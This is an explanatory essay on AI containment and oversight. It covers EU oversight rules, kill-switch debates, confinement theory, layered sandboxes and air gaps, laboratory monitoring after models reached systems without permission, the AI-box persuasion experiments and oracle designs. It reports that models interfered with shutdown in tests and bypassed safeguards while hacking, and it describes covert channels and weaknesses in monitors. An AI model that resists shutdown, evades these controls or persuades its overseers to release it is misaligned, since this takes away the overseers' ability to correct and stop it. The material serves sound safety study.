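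As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article names automation bias as something overseers should stay aware of. For certain systems that identify people remotely, by their faces for example, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

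Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had delayed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Whether people can do what Article 14 describes depends largely on the pace of the work. A loan officer who has the applicant's whole file, an hour to read it and no penalty for disagreeing with the software has a fair chance of spotting a bad recommendation. Someone who must approve a recommendation every 20 seconds does not, even though both have the same right to overrule the system. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias looks the weakest. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent the bias, and Mackworth's warning about the danger zone did not help his participants.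 The two-person rule is better because each person must check separately, though both may have seen the same suggested match.

The article is more demanding when read as a rule for designers, because a system that nobody can effectively oversee would then not comply, however conscientious its overseer. A maker could meet that standard by slowing the system down, building in alarms or reducing what a person has to read. Regulators have not yet shown how strictly they will apply it.

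Much of the AI that worries containment researchers falls outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use, so a very capable agent that corrects invoices would probably not qualify. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, when developers know least about a model's alignment.

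### Who decides to press the button?

Switching off an AI service may itself do harm. IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* points out that a shutdown could disrupt critical services that rely on the model. On a factory floor, by contrast, anyone who sees a colleague in danger can press the emergency button, and the worst result of a mistake is some lost production. The article also raises the question of who should have the authority to shut down an AI agent inside business software that a company has bought: the supplier or the customer's head of IT.

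A supervisor may hesitate to shut down a service because she would have to explain a false alarm to everyone it inconvenienced, and waiting another ten minutes usually has no consequences. A capable system might also try to persuade her to wait longer. Uber's engineers had faced a similar choice on a smaller scale when they made their software wait a second before emergency braking. They wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent stops and to let the operator take control if the danger was real.

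Operators can avoid the hesitation by deciding beforehand when to shut down. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. A firm could set its invoice agent to stop whenever it opens a payroll file, leaving a person to decide only whether to restart it. A mistaken stop then loses the firm an afternoon's work. Bainbridge noted that this doesn't work for an aircraft in flight, because somebody has to stabilise it rather than switch it off. An AI service that hospitals or banks had come to depend on would be more like the aircraft than the invoice agent.

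American politicians have begun to argue about who should be able to shut down the largest systems. IT Brew reports that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to halt them. According to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), it would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown when necessary, but the bill had stalled by late September. A Senate bill announced that month proposes an "emergency button".

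On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order setting up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider a kill switch as one option, but the order doesn't require any company to build one. About two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a state bill that would have made AI companies provide a kill switch. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government also turned down calls for one in September 2026.

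Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. If a supervisor has to find out during an emergency whether she may stop a system, and whose permission she needs, she loses time just as she would if the switch itself were slow.

### "Just unplug it"

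*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports President Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them".

Sometimes they can. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that stopping an AI in one building or data centre could be trivially easy. Someone could pull the plug, cut the power or block its internet access. At a global level, according to the article, a kill switch might go as far as shutting down the internet.

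Cutting the power works when the system runs at one site, no copies are running elsewhere, and nobody depends on it so heavily that they would keep it going or quickly turn it back on. An experimental model on a single laboratory's computers may meet all three conditions, but a popular commercial model meets none. The Indian Express notes that such systems run in data centres around the world, with robust backups to preserve their work during an outage. If somebody cut the power to a computer in Oregon that was serving a firm in Leeds, the firm might notice nothing, because the AI company would send the firm's next request to another machine elsewhere.

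Switching off a model everywhere might not stop an agent either. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor, and the harness (the software that runs the model as an agent) to the stage, the script and the audience. If one model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to another company's. He adds that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet, often across several computers. He thinks the only way to guarantee that a kill switch works is to shut down the whole internet.

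Nguyen is describing the worst case, in which nobody knows where the harness is or whoever runs it refuses to stop it. His comparison may also overstate how reliable the replacement is, since a different model might decline the harmful task or do it badly. A guarantee is a very high standard, since most safety equipment, including the fence round a robot, only makes harm much less likely.

An organisation that knows which agents it is running has better options than cutting the power. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises IT departments to list their agents, give each one its own identity and limit what that identity can reach, so that they can withdraw its access if necessary. The firm in Leeds could cancel the agent's password. The agent could then no longer change the invoices, whichever model it used and wherever that model ran, and the firm's other software would keep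 working. This works only for agents the firm knows about, on systems it controls. Jason Rebholz, who runs Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal off switch is "near impossible to implement today", and recommends that companies control their own agents and keep other people's out.

The off switch must also be out of the AI's reach. In some laboratory tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The tests were artificial and don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they are a good reason to put the switch in hardware or in a separate system that the AI can't alter. On 28 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia launched Sentry, which is meant to monitor AI agents at the hardware level and quarantine any that leave their boundaries, but it is too new to have a track record.

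Even a perfect switch can't undo what an AI has already done. If the invoice agent has sent £40,000 to the wrong supplier, cancelling its password won't bring the money back. A developer also can't switch off a copy of the weights if it doesn't know which computer the copy is on.

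## What barriers can be put around an AI, and what does each one stop?

An off switch can't undo harm, so developers also put barriers around a system beforehand. Computer scientists were working on such barriers half a century ago because people already had to run programs they didn't trust.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. Suppose a company gives its payroll to a tax program that another firm wrote and still owns. The program might get the sums wrong, or it might pass the salary data to its owner. The company can use wrong sums as evidence when it asks for a refund, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

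Lampson called preventing the leak the confinement problem. The aim is to run a program so that it can pass information only to the program that called it, which here is the customer's. The method has to work for any program, including one written to leak. Lampson accepted that confinement might stop some programs from working, as long as none leaked.

A confined program must have no memory of earlier jobs, or it could store the salaries and hand them over the next time its owner ran it. A rule of "total isolation", which forbids the program to call any other program, is then enough to confine it. This is the simplest solution, but Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical", because programs depend on the operating system for nearly everything. They must call it even to open a file or to take turns with other programs on a shared processor. A totally isolated tax program could do little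 more than arithmetic on the figures it received at the start.

Lampson therefore let a confined program call another program only if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. Nobody can confine the operating system, so the customer has to trust it to guard every route by which data might leave. Some routes are storage channels, which are anything the program can write and others can later read. Some are legitimate channels, such as the bill for the job, which the owner has to see. The rest are covert channels, side effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how busy the program makes the computer. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

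Lampson proposed letting the customer set the contents of bills and side effects in advance. The customer can work out the price from a published tariff and send a purchase order, which the owner may accept or refuse. For side effects, the operating system might have to slow the program down until its use of the machine matched what the customer had specified. Because this could be expensive, Lampson suggested that customers who could accept some leakage might instead limit how much information a covert channel could carry.

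Such a limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. A channel that carries only one bit a second can leak a twelve-character password, at eight bits a character, in 96 seconds. Leaking a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years.

An AI system can do harm that falls outside Lampson's problem. His leaking program needed an owner outside to collect the data, but an AI can alter a file or send a payment without outside help. An AI's answers can also lead to harm. Lampson had no reason to worry about what the program told its caller, because the data already belonged to the caller.

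### From the sandbox to the locked building

Developers can place one barrier inside another. The table lists them in order from the software closest to the program to the walls of the building. It ends with limits on output, which control what reaches the system's users.

| Barrier | What it is for | What it leaves uncovered | Burden on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Lets a program use only listed files and resources | Faults in the sandbox software, and misuse of the listed files | Small, though somebody must keep the list up to date |
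| Virtual machine | Gives a program a simulated computer of its own | Faults in the software that runs the simulation | Extra setting-up and some loss of speed |
| Network perimeter | Restricts which other computers a system can contact | Misuse of permitted connections | Tools that need the web stop working or need approval |
| Air gap | Removes every network connection | Test records, hardware, and whatever people carry in or out | Staff work on site and move data by hand |
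| Electromagnetic shielding | Blocks radio signals to and from the equipment | Cables and people | Special rooms, where phones don't work |
| Locked building | Keeps outsiders away from the machines and the weights stored on them | Anything that travels over a network, and mistakes by staff | Entry checks and escorted visitors |
| Limits on output | Restricts what a system can tell people | Harm from the answers it may still give | Less useful answers |

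The firm in Leeds could use a sandbox to give its invoice agent the invoice folder and nothing else. The agent would still share an operating system with the firm's other software. A virtual machine would give it its own operating system, and the firm could replace this simulated computer with a clean one every evening. A network perimeter could let the agent reach the accounting software but not the rest of the internet. None of these would stop it from writing a wrong total on an invoice, because it has permission to change invoices.

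An air gap would make the agent nearly useless, because someone would have to carry the invoices to it on a disk and bring the corrections back. It suits a model under test better than one in service, but even for testing it is expensive. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, an article on Lowyat.NET, reports former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's view that air-gapping would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world. He questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost. An air gap is also harder to maintain than it sounds. Babcock and colleagues point out that developers may accidentally create a connection while trying to get round a technical problem. Factory workers similarly defeat safeguards to get round problems in their work.

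Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off as they work. In 2016 it was mainly a military technology, and a developer whose machines are still connected to the internet would gain little from it.

Physical containment, such as air gaps, shielding and locked buildings, has the advantage of not depending on a program to judge each request correctly. But it can't distinguish an invoice from a payroll file. A sandbox can let one through and block the other because it is software that applies a list of permissions, but like other software, it has faults.

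In 2016, Babcock and colleagues judged sandboxes and virtual machines well worth using but not fully secure, because people were still finding security faults in them. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) reported in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that every major sandbox and virtual machine product they had examined had had a critical fault discovered within the previous two years. Those products have changed since, so the finding is weak evidence about any particular one today.

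A 2016 proposal recommends building an AI's container from several different mechanisms, so that a fault in one doesn't open the whole container. The AI could reach an outer layer only after breaking through an inner one. Developers would put alarms in the outer layers, where the AI would find them harder to detect or avoid, and try to shut it down before it got any further.

### Six requirements for a container

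Most of the six requirements that Babcock and colleagues set out in 2016 concern whether researchers can trust their test results.

Suppose researchers run a new model on a computer with no network connection to see whether it would approve a fraudulent invoice. The model rejects the invoice, but for several reasons they could be wrong to conclude that it can be trusted with the accounts.

A model being tested may have had access to something its developers didn't know about, such as notes left over from an earlier test. The container should therefore have no unintended channels in or out, so that developers know exactly what the model interacts with. The log may also be false, so the container should protect the log and the debugging tools to ensure that a programmer inspecting the model sees the computation it actually performed.

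The model may have tried something worse while it was considering the invoice. Reliable automatic checks, which Babcock and colleagues call tripwires, should stop the run if the model enters parts of the computer it has no reason to use. The model shouldn't be able to remove these checks or inspect them in detail.

If the model hesitated before rejecting the invoice, the researchers will want to know why. They should be able to rerun the test with extra instruments and get the same behaviour, so any randomness has to come from a starting number they control.

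Another test may have affected this one. A secure reset returns the hardware to its original state after a test, but it only works if the model never had the chance to rewrite the firmware, the built-in software that controls a device. Test isolation, the last of the six, stops experiments that run at the same time or on the same hardware from communicating. Without it, a second model on the same computer could have warned the first about the invoice.

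The air gap in this example helps only with the requirement about channels, and only partly, because it cuts the network connection but leaves the old notes on the disk. It does nothing for the log, the tripwires or the reset. Two models on the same disconnected computer may still be able to communicate. These shortcomings are a good reason to add other barriers rather than to drop the air gap. Babcock and colleagues describe preventing internet access as the most obvious part of closing off unintended channels.

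In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues treat the whole container as a temporary place to study a system while developers work on more lasting forms of safety. One is corrigibility, which means the system helps its developers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. Another is for the system to learn what people value and act on it. A system with both properties wouldn't need a container, but they thought developers were very unlikely to achieve both on the first attempt.

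### Light, medium and heavy containment

Babcock and colleagues grade containment by how much it burdens the developer, not by how well it works. Light containment is about as burdensome as adopting a new software library. Their example is putting the computer's off-button within reach.

Medium containment noticeably reduces performance or makes the system harder to develop. A current example is the monitoring OpenAI described in August 2026, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

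Heavy containment severely limits how well the system works, how easily people can develop it or how useful it is. One proposal is to restrict an AI's output to answers to a few multiple-choice questions, so that it has little opportunity to persuade anyone. Babcock and colleagues think this would be effective but would make the system much harder to study and much less useful. Heavy methods are attractive because researchers may be able to prove that these methods work against a particular kind of weakness.

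In 2016, some researchers thought that AI research needed only light containment and that developers were unlikely to adopt anything more. They expected this to become inadequate once a system had shown that it could improve itself. Most earlier work had focused on heavy methods, and they knew of none that had looked for the best containment a developer could realistically afford.

The 2017 guidelines warn that if a container gets in the way too much, a researcher may break something essential to its security to keep working. A moderately strong container that researchers leave alone could therefore protect people better than a stronger one that they keep switching off.

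### What laboratories do now

By the autumn of 2026, the leading laboratories had accepted barriers with noticeable drawbacks, after several incidents in which their models reached systems without permission. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI restarted the training of its most advanced models in October without access to the live internet. It intends to keep this restriction until it considers its other safeguards adequate.

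OpenAI's models now practise on stored copies of web pages and in simulated internet environments, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. This is meant to let them learn tasks that involve the web without touching anyone else's systems. For example, a model learning to book train tickets can fill in a copy of the form a thousand times without buying a ticket, but it won't learn about changes made to the real form after the copy was stored. Stored pages could also help with reproducibility, because they don't change between visits.

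Training without live internet access isolates a model less than an air gap does. Business Standard reports that after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI reduced the connections its models might use to reach the internet but kept some for measurement, logging and identity checks. OpenAI then had AI agents test those services, and they found faults in almost every one. OpenAI says it has since corrected its software and tightened the network restrictions. The faults support the advice in the 2017 guidelines that a container needs long, independent review, because people who build a security system are poor judges of whether others could break it.

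OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*, names four kinds of safeguard: alignment, sandboxing, measures that block harmful actions, and monitoring. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, says OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone isn't enough for highly capable models. It describes nested layers of isolation around models in training, including sandboxes with restricted permissions, virtual machines, and boundaries around the network and cloud services. The controls OpenAI announced in August were similarly meant to ensure that compromising one job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or to the company's other networks.

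OpenAI's isolation rules also cover the code that a model writes and any other software that could be compromised while processing the model's output. The strictest rules apply to all work related to cyberattacks and to work with Astra, a family of models that the company thinks may have critical hacking abilities. In August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting because their computing environments didn't yet meet the new standard.

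Monitoring begins with simple detectors that check the model's internal activity at each token, or small unit of text, it produces. They pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators, which search the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't.

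The pause itself takes much less time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 to stop research jobs. Before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorises that job. Once Control Room receives an order to stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request, so a failure stops the research instead of leaving it unsupervised. Every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, an argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

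An agent that acts every 8.6 seconds, like the one in the earlier example, would act about four more times in those 35 seconds, and about 420 times in the hour that the alert and the staff's decision might take. Control Room can also accept a stop order directly from monitoring software, which would save the time people need to decide but could cause more mistaken stops.

OpenAI relaxes some of these barriers when its own staff start using a model. The model may get wider access to the internet and to the company's code, internal systems and Slack messages, IT之家 reports. Monitoring at this stage focuses on attempts to get round security limits and on sensitive information going to unauthorised places.

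In October 2026, Anthropic extended similar limits on live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It moved some public tests offline and dropped others. Anthropic also warned that alignment training alone may not prevent unintended actions, and OpenAI gave a similar warning about sandboxing a month later. Both companies therefore use several layers, though neither has shown how much protection the combination provides.

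Containment also has to suit the people who use a product. Anthropic says in an engineering post that it needed a different design for each of its three main agent products because each has a different audience. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for, but a user may also direct it to do harm, out of malice or carelessness. Containment designed only to restrain the AI would miss this second danger, because the request comes from someone with permission to give instructions.

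Isolation matters most when testers deliberately remove other safeguards. To measure how well a model can hack, they may switch off the protections that would normally block hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says its models were intentionally run this way in the cyber tests that led to the company's summer incidents. Anthropic ran its own tests of this kind on dedicated computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. That protects the company and its customers, but protecting everyone else requires a separate barrier between the test and the internet.

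The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the model internet access in one of its tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute is now building network controls to restrict when agents can go online, and introducing monitoring that should detect and block a harmful agent during the test.

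## Could the AI talk a person into letting it out?

Every useful container has one deliberate opening, because somebody has to read what the AI produces. The firm in Leeds could run its invoice agent in a locked room with no network connection and have it print a list of corrections. The list is useless to the firm unless somebody reads it, and once a clerk reads it and changes the invoices, the AI is affecting the firm's accounts through her.

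A capable AI might choose its answers for their effect on the reader. In the containment literature, that reader is the gatekeeper, who communicates with a contained AI and could release it or act on its advice. The joke about the machine behind the desk assumes that the people in the room would still want to keep it there after talking to it.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky's test of this assumption grew out of an argument, which he retells as a conversation in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list. One person proposes sealing an AI in hardware with a single channel to its programmers. Another replies that an AI more intelligent than people would simply convince the programmers to let it out. The first can't imagine how, since he can always say no, so they agree to try it with a human playing the AI.

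The two players talk in a private text chat. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for at least two hours, but may resist in any way he likes, including by refusing to be convinced by anything. If he holds out, the AI player pays him an agreed sum. The first two runs had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards, and reports that he had already kept to its limits on the AI player. Under these rules, the AI player may not offer the gatekeeper money or anything else outside the game, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count.

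Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20. Both let him out. Yudkowsky (2002) reports in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the second game took about four hours because McFadzean kept listening after the two hours were up. Other people later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. In total, he was let out in three of the five games.

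The players may reveal only the result of a game unless both agree to share more. The transcripts of Yudkowsky's five games remain unpublished. He wanted to stop sceptics from reading whatever had persuaded someone else and deciding that it wouldn't have worked on them.

Justin Corwin ran 26 similar trials. According to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, he set no time limit and approached his subjects himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. Forum users credit Corwin with 24 wins, but LessWrong's summary states only that both men won many times, though not every time.

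Other players have had mixed results. One, known as Tuxedage, won a game, then accepted the two highest bids for a rematch to find out whether the win had been luck, and lost both. One of those losses lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The gatekeeper in that game had paid $300 to play, with $750 at stake if the AI got out.

### What a few private games can show

Yudkowsky meant the experiment for people who said nothing an AI could say would change their minds. If such a person sincerely decides to let the AI out even once, they were wrong about themselves, so a handful of games is fair evidence for this purpose.

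Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment is poor evidence of how often a gatekeeper would give in. Even if his five opponents had been a random sample, three releases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. At first he played only people who recommended boxing an AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded, and later he played people who were willing to pay. He also decided when to stop. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" on his own page.

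Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot judge how hard the gatekeepers tried. The programmer Hal Finney raised this within days of the second game. He wondered what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and suggested that other people question gatekeepers in public before a game, so that everyone could see how committed they were. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time.

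The gatekeepers also knew that there was no AI. If they let it out, they lost $10 or $20 and perhaps some pride, while a real gatekeeper might expect to lose a job or cause a disaster. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a sceptical essay, compares them with prison guards, who seldom release anyone voluntarily, even prisoners more intelligent than themselves. It argues that Yudkowsky would be unlikely to talk his way out of a real prison in a few hours. The objection is sensible, but a guard can do his job without listening to the prisoners, whereas a gatekeeper has to read the AI's answers because the laboratory built the AI to get them.

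Some of the rules favour the AI player. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to have provided one, and within the game the cure is real. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can declare that a week has passed. The gatekeeper can't consult friends or insist on a committee. In a comment on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a game the AI player lost, one reader notes that with a real AI he would sleep on the question and ask other clever people about it.

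Having a human play the AI may understate the risk. If a person can sometimes succeed in an evening, a system that is more persuasive and has months to try might succeed more often. Nobody could measure that in 2002, but researchers have since compared the persuasiveness of AIs and humans.

### How persuasive are current systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a person trying to win them over, and rated the proposal again. Half of these conversations lasted 14 minutes or less. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated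 to politics, and the table gives changes in agreement relative to that group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained by the humans | Extra points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, four of whom had been world champions, voted on which proposals to argue for and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best of them could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points in the first experiment and 4.1 in the one after coaching. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large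 as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did about as well as the coached debaters. The limits reduced its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

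In the last experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They chose after a conversation with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

None of these participants was guarding anything. Nobody had asked or trained them to resist, or told them that giving in would be dangerous, and the most they could lose was £1. A gatekeeper would know that the other party was an AI, and might already want something from it or fear it. People often warm to an idea without acting on it, so a shift of about 13 points in someone's opinion of a policy can't be used to calculate the probability that a trained gatekeeper would let an AI out. Hackenburg and colleagues do say that one risk of persuasive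 AI is that a system with harmful aims might influence the people who audit it.

Their results remove one reason for confidence, the belief that a machine would be easier to resist than a skilled human. In 2002 Yudkowsky had to play the AI himself because no program could. By 2026 several commercial models could argue in text better than champion debaters, at least with strangers about public policy.

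The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. Fading doesn't help if the gatekeeper has already released the system, so a laboratory could require a delay before any release, and the consent of a colleague who hasn't spoken to the AI. The study didn't measure how much persuasion wears off overnight, so we can't tell from it how long the delay should be.

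Such rules cover only the decision to release the AI. A gatekeeper who would never release it may still follow its advice every day, since the AI is there to give advice, and automation bias makes her less likely to question it. Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box experiment exclude this danger, because the person playing the AI doesn't win by giving advice that a real AI could use to escape unless the gatekeeper also decides to release it.

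### An AI that may only answer questions

One way to make an AI less able to talk its way out is to limit what it can tell people. The mildest such limit is to make it an oracle, which only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, they considered physical security, which questions would be safe to ask, and how an oracle might manipulate the people around it. An oracle that answers in free text can still write a persuasive case for actions it can't take itself, such as paying a supplier.

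In the same year, Yampolskiy proposed confining an AI so that it could affect the outside world only by answering questions over a single output channel. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from that arrangement and call the confined AI an oracle. They assume that the confinement is perfect, but that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle. They also assume that the oracle is intelligent enough to find that answer and that release brings it the highest possible reward. It will therefore give that answer unless the designers remove it from the list of permitted answers or change what earns a reward. The paper proposes one design for each of these two approaches.

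### Ten questions with four options

The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe. Its designers limit how much information it can send, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, so the answers to ten such questions carry 20 bits and can be combined in 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways.

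A page of text allows far more possible replies than the million or so allowed by the ten multiple-choice answers. At eight bits a character, a page of 3,000 characters carries 24,000 bits, while the ten answers would fill only two and a half characters. Much of the page is redundant, because English is predictable and a reader can often guess the next letter. But even if each character carried only one bit of real information, the page would hold 3,000 bits, and the number of possible pages would have 904 digits.

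The firm in Leeds could use such an oracle to check ten invoices at a time. For each one, the oracle might choose between "correct", "wrong total", "wrong supplier" and "needs a person to look at it".

| Form of the answer | Bits | What the clerk learns |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 1 | Whether anything in the batch is wrong |
| Ten questions with four options | 20 | Which invoices are wrong, and roughly how |
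| One page of free text | Up to 24,000 | What is wrong and why, the right figures, and anything else the AI noticed |

With 20 bits, the AI has almost no room to build an argument, and the firm can read every option before the AI sees the first invoice. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment somewhat supports the idea that narrowing the channel weakens persuasion, although their AI still had about 50 words per reply, far more than 20 bits.

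The clerk loses most of what made the AI useful. She learns that the seventh invoice has the wrong total, but she has to find the right one herself. The AI gives no reasons, so she can't check its judgement without redoing its work. If two of the suppliers are really the same company billing twice, the AI can't report it, because nobody thought to put that option on the list.

An AI can answer some difficult questions even if it is limited to very short outputs. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine asking an oracle which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. To judge its choice, people could fund that project and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The oracle only names a project from a list, but it may draw on a great deal of knowledge to choose one.

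Limiting the number of bits an AI can output restricts how much it can say, but even a one-bit answer can cause serious harm. If a hospital asks whether a new drug is safe to give to patients, a wrong yes or no could kill people. Supervisors therefore need to choose the questions as carefully as the list of allowed answers.

Small amounts of information also add up. If the firm checks ten invoices every working day, the AI will have sent about 5,000 bits after a year, enough for a paragraph of 625 characters. Armstrong and O'Rourke deal with this by rewarding the oracle for each answer separately, so that it gains nothing by using today's answer to prepare for tomorrow's. They see a similar problem with using two oracles. If five bits is the most that people consider safe, a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits, could be split so that each oracle gives half the answer,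 but two halves that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. They advise checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, and not splitting the question if nobody can check the first half alone. The five-bit limit is only an illustration, because nobody knows how short a dangerous message could be.

### Answers written as if nobody will read them

A short answer can still change the thing it predicts. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week and investors believe it, they will buy the share and push up its price. An oracle rewarded for correct predictions would then do well by naming whichever share its announcement would lift the most.

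Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the reward for influencing readers and leaves the length of the answer alone. It works in four steps:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer people can measure later, such as how many invoices the firm will receive next month. The oracle gives a number.
2. A random process decides whether anyone will see that number. Occasionally, perhaps one time in a hundred, it hides the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
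3. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and is off before anyone reads its answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the end of the month, compares the prediction with the real number and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

Written as a formula, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where o is the oracle's answer and F is the true figure. I equals 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't. S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score for an honest estimate, such as minus the square of the error.

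Suppose the firm is equally likely to receive 400 or 600 invoices. If the oracle answers 500, it is wrong by 100 either way and loses 10,000 points. If it answers 400, it loses nothing half the time and 40,000 points the other half, or 20,000 on average. Its best answer is 500, the average of what it expects. It can't improve its score by flattering or frightening the reader, because every answer that somebody reads scores zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram in which nothing that happens in the world where people read the answer affects the reward.

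Armstrong and O'Rourke tried a small version, training a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, publishing a prediction changed the company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero when nobody saw its predictions, but its public predictions remained wrong because it was still predicting what profits would have been if nothing had been published. The experiment shows that the scoring works as intended, but the network was far too simple to manipulate anyone.

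This kind of error is welcome in a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. For example, a counterfactual oracle might predict that a firm will run out of cash in March if nobody reads the warning, and the firm could then borrow money in February. The design is less suitable for forecasts that need to be right after people have read them, such as a published estimate of company profits.

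It has other restrictions too. Questions have to be about something measurable, because the automatic system must be able to score the answers. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, people must be prepared to test it even if they never see the prediction. After an erasure, they can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then base its answer on a world in which people had read the second one's reply. Learning is also slow. If one answer in a hundred is hidden and scored, and the oracle needs 1,000 scored answers to become accurate, people will have to ask it about 100,000 questions. The 2021 paper describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so real users wouldn't lose any answers.

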